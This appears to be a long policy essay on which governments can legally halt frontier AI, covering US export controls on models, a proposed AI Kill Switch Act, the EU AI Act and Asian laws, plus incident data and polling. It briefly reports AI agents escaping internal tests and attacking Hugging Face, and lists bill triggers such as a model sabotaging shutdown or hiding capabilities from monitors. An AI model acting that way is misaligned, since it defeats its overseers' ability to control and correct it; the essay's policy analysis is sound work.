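While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. It first released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The general release followed on 9 July.

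OpenAI's own rules would have let it go ahead. The company said the model had not reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it had found the beginnings of an attack but not a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

No statute required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar ones by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements let officials examine a model before its public release but don't give them the power to forbid that release.

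OpenAI described its decision as voluntary and wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's closest rival. A company can consent under those conditions, but its consent is weak evidence that it thought the request was justified.

### How far do export controls stretch?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's regulations allow it to tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the company's product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and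 Russia.

Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using these provisions as Lutnick did. Earlier export rules had covered a model's weights, but not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export if the code stays where it is. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to such use, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department doesn't yet have this power. It is also odd to use a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to bar a programmer in Canada.

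The government's best answer is that Mythos is publicly known to be skilled at hacking, and that a spy can do great harm with it without possessing its weights. This is a strong argument for updating the law, but a less convincing one that existing law already covers remote use.

### The order, the framework and the accord

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seems to rule out this kind of intervention. The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three parts that matter here:

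- **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- **Early access.** Developers may volunteer to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.
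- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

The last of these protects developers much less than it appears to. It prevents officials from using that section as the basis for a licence, but another clause preserves any power agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence without contradicting the order. Anthropic could not have sued him for ignoring the order's spirit either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

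Officials finished the early-access framework in August, and the companies that came to the White House to discuss it agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reports. The White House did not plan to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), and the public still couldn't read it in October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. One public description, quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is that the framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means August 2026, the framework will apply to more developers as the rest of the field catches up.

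On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models are to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it.

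The accord doesn't oblige a company to stop work if the auditor finds a serious fault. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the president's signature doesn't exempt them from antitrust law.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics on the left and the right argue that the early-access framework is effectively mandatory. The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls it de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the executive order had really created an involuntary system of pre-approval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

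The White House presents participation as the companies' choice. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it denied overseeing AI models at all, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But when the Fable ban ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

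The critics were right about June, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners and OpenAI launched with customers the government had cleared. The situation since August is less clear. A developer can legally decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government might therefore never examine that company's models. But the Commerce Department can still send another letter like the one in June, which gives companies good reason to cooperate. Outsiders can't tell how often officials have asked for a delay.

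An official licence would have some advantages for developers. Like a driver who fails a test, a developer refused a licence would know what was required and could try again. A developer without access to the framework doesn't know whether its next model is covered or how long the government may take. Keeping the thresholds secret has some justification, because a published list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA might help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the appeals procedure or the names of the participating companies.

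### Does any current power reach a training run?

The June order and the GPT-5.6 delay both concerned finished models. Under existing law, the government would find it much harder to stop a developer from training its next model.

| Power | What it allows | Could it stop a training run in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners receive a technology | Only indirectly, by keeping foreign staff off the work |
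| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Hard to justify unless a foreign party has an interest in the run |
| Defense Production Act | The president can put defence orders first, allocate materials and demand information | It isn't meant for this, but defence orders could tie up a company's computers |
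| Voluntary testing agreements | Officials can examine a model before release | No |
| Computer crime laws | Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to break into computers | No, since they punish a crime afterwards |

Export controls come closest to a power to order a pause, because telling a foreign colleague about a controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California. Mayer Brown thinks that on a broad reading of Lutnick's letter, foreign employees who build or maintain a company's AI infrastructure might need licences. A laboratory that suddenly lost all its foreign engineers could find it very hard to continue a large training run, but its American staff could legally carry on. Lutnick also doesn't seem to have wanted to shut foreign employees out, since his second letter let Anthropic's use Mythos again. Export controls on chips don't let the government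 stop domestic training either, because a chip that an American seller ships to a data centre in Texas never leaves the country.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and is mainly meant to increase production. In theory, the government could use it to order so much computing for the military that a company had little left for training. A court might well question using the act to prevent production instead. President Biden's 2023 order used the act more modestly, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The reports couldn't have stopped a run, but the government would at least have known that one was happening.

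### The states

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, but neither gives officials the power to halt a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state could have a developer fined for reporting late that a model was out of control. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Perez finds that state AI laws generally require reports, assessments or disclosure rather than letting officials interrupt a system.

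California came closer to creating such a power in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

Even the reporting laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, after Republican legislators failed to get a ban on state AI rules through Congress, Trump told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against such rules (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so his agencies have to persuade a court that a federal law overrides it. That is difficult because Congress has passed so little on AI.

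### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill that would let the federal government stop an AI system (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary of homeland security would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its capabilities from monitors, gaining access to its own weights, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

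The secretary could then order the developer to limit access to the model, cut its computing power, disable one of its abilities or shut it down, depending on how serious and urgent the danger was. The developer would carry out the order, since the government would have no switch of its own, and inspectors could check compliance. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their AI, and at that rate a company at the threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days.

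The Lieu and Moran bill is much better law than the June directive. It names the official, lists the grounds and requires a proportionate response. Some of the grounds are still very broad. One is that a model has pursued a goal its developer never intended, which could describe a catastrophe or an ordinary bug. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier complains that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, when and on what. The bill at least makes clear who would use one.

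Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also fears that companies would do no more than meet the official standard, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. Events in July partly support his first point, because until OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, a federal official would have had nobody to send an order to. The objection is weaker for a model that misbehaves for weeks, or whose developer knows about the problem and refuses to act.

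The bill may also not cover the kind of system that prompted it. According to Anadolu, it applies to companies that offer a system to outside users and earn money from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in an internal test. Unless the bill's definitions are broader than Anadolu's account suggests, they could exclude unreleased models, including those still in training. Amodei's proposal to let the government block training would close this gap, and a separate bill to ban superintelligence would go much further, but neither is law.

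### A government that restricts models but rejects a slowdown

The people who currently hold these powers don't want to use them for a pause. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised he would "never stifle" AI's growth. Asked about working with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But three months earlier, his administration had forced two American models off the market.

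These positions are consistent if the aim is to stay ahead. Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners protects the American lead, while delaying the next training run might give some of it away. The June order is therefore not a sign that the government is starting to favor a pause. Opponents of a pause still have reason to worry, because a later president who wanted a slowdown would inherit the same powers and could try to use them with as little explanation.

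No court has decided whether the June order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable because it employs developers in Canada (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no export classification covers models that people use over the internet (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*) and that the government had exceeded its authority under both export-control and emergency-powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane (2026) confirm.

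It might have lost the chance to continue anyway. In an earlier dispute over export licences, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal as moot because the State Department had ended its policy of refusing the licences. Courts sometimes make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but the challenger must show that it will probably face the same treatment again. So the government can impose a short ban and lift it before a judge rules.

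The Export Control Reform Act makes a challenge harder still by exempting decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to sue federal agencies for acting unreasonably. A developer would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Mayer Brown's doubts suggest that the first argument could succeed, and courts are wary of agencies that claim vast new powers under old statutes. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did in September when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A six-month pause ordered under the export control law would give judges far more time to rule than the 19 days that Fable was unavailable, and they could end the pause early if they accepted Legion's argument.

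## Which other governments have a legal power to stop an AI system?

The US government had to adapt an export law to take Fable off the market. Some other governments have laws that directly address halting AI. Most of these laws cover products and services already in use, and none clearly lets an official halt a training run.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez searched forty documents for a binding requirement to stop AI. They included laws meant mainly to govern AI, international principles, technical standards and developers' own safety policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, so the total is weak evidence of how common powers to halt AI are worldwide.

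A rule counted if it let a public authority order a halt, made a private party carry one out, or required developers to build in a way of halting the system. The halt had to affect the whole system or service, so a rule about suspending one abusive user didn't qualify. Seven of the forty qualified. One is a Californian law on labelling AI-made content, which requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labels. Each of the other six lets a public authority order some kind of halt.

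| Law | Who can order a halt | On what grounds | What the order reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | European Commission | It is "necessary and appropriate" | The model's availability in the EU |
| EU AI Act, on high-risk systems | National authorities | The system presents a risk or breaks the rules | Sale of the system and, through a recall, its use |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A running system or service |
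| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | Science minister | An investigation finds a breach | The company's supply of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies | A serious incident or, for older systems, a risk of serious harm | A running system and its sale |
| China, measures on generative AI (2023) and human-like services (2026) | Several regulators | The provider won't correct a breach, or the case is serious | The service |

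Many governments have nothing comparable. Perez notes that Britain, Canada, India and Australia had no binding AI statute in July 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding provision on general-purpose AI in ten of the twenty places it compared. Officials who did have enforcement powers generally worked outside the bodies responsible for AI.

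Other governments might also use laws that don't mention AI, as Washington did in June, so counting only AI laws can underestimate what they can do.

### The European Union's power over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The strongest lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the AI Act's *Article 93* (European Commission).

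The Act calls this a request, but under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

Article 93 sets a looser condition for recalling a model than for requiring safeguards against a large-scale danger. The Commission can require those safeguards only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. Judges might still expect strong evidence for a recall, since it can cost a developer far more than a safeguard, but the wording doesn't settle how much.

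The Commission can at least gather that evidence itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides for access to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and anything the developer's employees can reach. To keep the developer from watching the tests, the Commission may also require it to switch off logging. In a dispute like the one over Fable, European officials could test the model themselves instead of relying on Amazon's findings or Anthropic's reply.

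Enforcement takes time. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make them legally binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The July regulation adds a faster route, which isn't in Perez's table. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might well challenge this, because the Commission issued the regulation under clauses that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and a ban on a model, even a temporary one, seems to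 go beyond that.

None of these orders clearly covers training, so a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep training the next one. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so it should at least be aware of the training.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. The developer must provide a "stop" button or something similar, and an organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk. National authorities can order a withdrawal or recall, but Perez points out that no public authority can press the button. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

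### What the Commission has done so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on sale, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from their tests. It sent both companies further questions on 6 November, because it had seen reports of individual incidents but didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted her officials had learned of some incidents from the press. The Commission is poorly placed to stop an escape if it learns of it that way.

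The Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Those proceedings could end in fines. The Commission can request a recall without opening them first, but it prefers to start with technical talks.

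Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some think it applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running in an internal test. A Commission official replied that the EU won't enforce the rules during testing, but they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

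If the official is right, the Commission has some power over unreleased models, but only after one has escaped. There would also be nothing to withdraw or recall, so the Commission would have to demand better safeguards.

### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse, even if nobody has broken a rule. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask a company to activate one it hasn't built. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no organisation to support it, would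 work in a real emergency.

Because the request can be made to a developer, it might apply to a model that a company is using internally. The law refers to shutting down the "operation" of the technology, so it is unclear whether training counts.

The country's newer law, the Framework Act on AI, has been in force since January 2026. It works more slowly because the science minister must investigate before ordering a company to stop or correct a breach of its duties, such as managing risk and assigning people to oversee high-impact systems. The power would not cover a developer that built something dangerous while following every rule.

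Vietnam's Law on AI, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more completely than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to act.

For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the state can act before a serious incident, as soon as it determines that a system poses a risk of serious harm. This transitional power ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. After that, officials using these provisions will have to wait for a serious incident, which would be too late if the first one caused irreversible harm.

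Chinese regulators designed their rules mainly to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, and correct the problem by retraining the model or similar means. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The 2026 measures cover services that interact with people in a human-like way. If a provider discovers a major security threat, it must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can order the service to stop on much the same grounds as in 2023. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), so a large developer would worry far more about losing the service. Under either set of measures, a developer could suspend its chatbot and continue training the model behind it.

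Perez's survey covers what these laws allow, so it doesn't show whether South Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese officials have used them on a frontier model.

### Why harmful AI usually keeps running

Perez also studied what happens when AI does harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. He excluded cases in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213 incidents from 2003 to 2026. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit didn't count as a stop. Of the 241 systems that stopped, companies withdrew 76, government agencies halted 58 and courts halted 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34, and an automatic cut-off inside the system stopped the other 32.

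In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. Perez classified another 506 as lacking legal authority, meaning that a way of stopping the system existed but nobody had the power to make anyone use it. American courts, for example, kept using the COMPAS program to predict reoffending, although journalists and litigants had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. In the remaining 126 cases, a stop was possible but the technology was missing, as when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

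The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of those 35 cases, and in 51 of the 64 that involved physical harm. If that holds for frontier models, giving an official the authority to stop one won't be enough.

These figures are uncertain. The database contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that somebody stopped in time, so the true share without a stop may well be lower than 80 per cent. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the cases first. They agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with fixed rules and his own judgement. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, choosing harder ones, and changed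 the classification of five.

The classification rule that matters most treats harm from AI-made content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez chose this because the main thing missing was a cross-border duty to remove such content, but he also accepted that nobody can reliably screen it out in advance, which is a technical problem. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical would cut the legal share from 80 to 41 per cent. Perez's own check reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, and the legal share stayed at 68 per cent or above.

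The reversal for agentic systems doesn't depend much on deepfakes, but it is based on very few cases. Of the 30 cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. We can learn more from them about self-driving cars than about a language model that escapes from a test.

Software agents may also be hard to stop because an agent's program and the model it relies on often run on different companies' servers, so stopping one can leave the other running. None of the laws in Perez's survey covers those servers, the chips inside them or their power supply.

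### One market and a model trained elsewhere

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies models in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU can order an American developer to withdraw a model from European customers, and can base the fine on the company's worldwide sales if it refuses. But the developer could comply fully and still run the model everywhere else.

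The June order against Anthropic had a much wider effect because the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners. A European ban would probably affect only users in Europe, since a company can check its users' rough location much more easily than their nationality. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks and kept it running elsewhere.

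The EU could try to demand that an AI system be withdrawn worldwide, but its judges might not support the demand. Perez contrasts two cases about Google's search results. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order to remove results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal.

A market ban also protects people only from a model's ordinary use. An agent running in an American data centre could still break into a European company's computers, even if its developer sold nothing in Europe. China's 2023 measures let officials take technical steps against foreign AI services, such as blocking them, but these steps have the same weakness.

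Several countries acting together might put pressure on a developer's own government. About 40 countries had barred the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States grounded it. But an international airline needs permission to land abroad, while an AI developer can train a model without any European customers. The US government might also side with the developer. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the planned proceedings could increase tensions.

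A ban limited to the EU is easier to justify than a worldwide halt ordered by the EU. It mainly restricts what people in Europe may use, and most of them can vote for the governments and parliament that made the law. A worldwide halt would also apply to Americans and Indians, who have no say in EU law. But if the danger comes from training the next model, an EU-only ban would leave Europeans exposed to the danger from training elsewhere.

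## What say should voters and legislatures have?

The EU's power to withdraw a model comes from a law that elected representatives passed for that purpose. Amodei now wants the US Congress to pass an AI law too, and so does Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator who wants to stop much of what Amodei's company does. They disagree about what the law should forbid, but both think the power to halt every developer should come from a legislature.

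### Why a legislature

A legislature can require a pause even from companies that won't agree to one. A statute can bind every developer in the country, including companies that don't exist yet, without the legal doubts that surround an order based on an old law. Congress could add an antitrust exemption at the same time.

The decision also depends on values. A pause might make a catastrophe less likely but delay a cancer drug, and no test of a model can show how much risk of catastrophe to accept to get the drug sooner. Legislators represent both the patients and everyone else at risk, and voters can remove those they think chose badly. At present each company sets its own tolerance for risk. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who wrote a bill with Sanders, said the arrangement "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by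 Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Can legislators do it well?

Congress is slow. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders and Casar's bill has not advanced since it went to a Senate committee in September. If the length of the tasks that models can finish alone is still doubling every four months, it grew by about half in the ten weeks after they introduced the bill.

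But a legislature doesn't have to vote on each model. In a speech on 2 December, Sanders said that if a restaurant made its customers sick, the health department would shut it down, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The department wouldn't need a new vote because its inspectors apply a law the legislature has already passed, just as the FAA used an existing statute to ground the 737 MAX. This is faster, but it leaves most of the decisions to officials. Legislators can keep some control by writing into the law which activities an agency may halt, on what evidence and for how long.

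Most legislators also know little about AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes Sanders as saying, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts". He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent. A colleague could cite other experts who think the danger is negligible. The usual solution is for an agency's scientists to estimate the risk and for legislators to decide how much risk to accept. That works well for bridges because engineers mostly agree, but AI experts disagree so much that whoever picks the scientists may largely determine the estimate.

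Lobbying is a more familiar worry. Elon Musk spent $474 million in the 2026 midterms on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The Republicans still lost both chambers, and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, so it is hard to tell how his spending affected AI policy. Money may matter more after a law passes, when an agency writes detailed rules that few voters track.

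People in Kenya and people who will be born in 2060 cannot vote for Congress. Their exclusion is a reason for legislators to consider their interests, but it does not justify leaving the decision to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, where they have no vote either. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, which would at least give other governments a say. A temporary halt would also leave later generations freer to choose than a catastrophe would.

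A law can protect later voters by lapsing unless legislators renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took the opposite approach, proposing a moratorium on the construction of AI data centres. It would last until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

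If Congress does not act, the March bill favors supporters of a pause, while a law that lapses favors opponents. Under the March bill, ending the moratorium would take a new law, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, so a president and 34 senators could keep the moratorium in force indefinitely. Under a law that lapses, a majority in either chamber could end a pause by declining to renew it. The lapsing law better suits anyone who fears that a ban will remain after the reasons for it are gone, but it also lets the industry wait for the expiry date and lobby hard as it approaches.

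### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls give legislators some idea of whether the public would accept a pause. The polling company Verasight asked about one directly in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, commissioned its own survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). Two more polls followed in 2026, one by CBS News and YouGov (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*) and one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

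| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | Do you support or oppose a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place"? | 67% in favour, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? (paraphrased) | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
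| CBS News | 2,051 adults, 16 to 18 September 2026 | Should AI development slow down or stop? (paraphrased) | Most want it slower, and very few want it stopped completely |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, published 8 October 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Verasight's wording probably raises support for a pause. It begins with the fact that "some experts" have proposed the idea, calls the pause temporary, and mentions neither China nor delayed medicines. CBS's wording tends to lower support. To most people "AI" includes the chatbot on their phone, so stopping it completely means losing something they use. The 30 per cent who told the Future of Life Institute "never" were rejecting superhuman AI, which they have never had. One person could consistently want to slow AI down, keep ChatGPT and prohibit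 superintelligence.

The institute's headline figure is that 64 per cent oppose developing superhuman AI until developers prove it safe. This combines two groups that Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports separately. Both groups oppose development now, but just over half of these people would allow it if a developer proved its system safe, and the rest would still oppose it.

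AP-NORC's question is the most neutral of the four, but it is about speed, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting a pause. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans answered "too fast", so a slowdown has support in both parties. Few people thought either party would handle AI better than the other.

A poll can't authorise a pause, because the respondents answered in seconds, and nobody chose them to decide for others or can hold them responsible for the result. A developer couldn't follow one as an instruction either, since 67 per cent support for a pause doesn't establish which models to stop, for how long or who should check compliance. A poll can show that people would probably accept a pause, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense, and this can reassure legislators who fear that voting for one would end their careers. If polls were the measure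 of the "public buy-in" that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires before its prohibition is lifted, whoever wrote the question would have considerable power over when the prohibition ended.

### Citizens who get time to think

Citizens' juries and assemblies try to find out what people would want if they knew more. In 2019 researchers in Manchester, working with Britain's data protection regulator, recruited two juries of 18 people who roughly reflected the population of England. Each jury met for five days and heard from expert witnesses. The researchers asked jurors whether people should use an accurate AI system that can't explain its decisions or a less accurate one that can. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but in hiring and criminal justice they cared at least as much about explanations. The regulator drew on the juries'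 work in guidance it published the next year.

Belgium asked a broader question in early 2024, when it held the EU's rotating presidency. It brought together 60 people, chosen by lot, for three weekends and asked them how the EU should deal with AI. But negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to shape them.

The British jurors distinguished between uses of AI in ways that a yes-or-no poll would not have recorded. A jury on a pause might likewise recommend stopping one kind of training while allowing another. However, neither the British juries nor the Belgian panel could make anyone follow their advice. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more effect in 1977 because an elected council had asked for its verdict and turned it into an ordinance. Such bodies also depend on their organisers, who choose the question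 and usually the witnesses. For AI, choosing the witnesses is as delicate as choosing the scientists who would advise Congress.

### Were the data-centre votes about AI?

On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI and most other internet services. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of the 41 votes, approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeating 13 that supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

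Five of the measures were complete bans, twelve were partial bans and nine were advisory. Only three, all in Maine, were temporary halts, each lasting six months. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

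Most people involved talked about the data centres themselves. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. In the Midwest, the most common restriction was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The article suggests that paying for a data centre's power supply may help developers win approval, but a voter who wanted to stop AI training would have little reason to care who paid for it.

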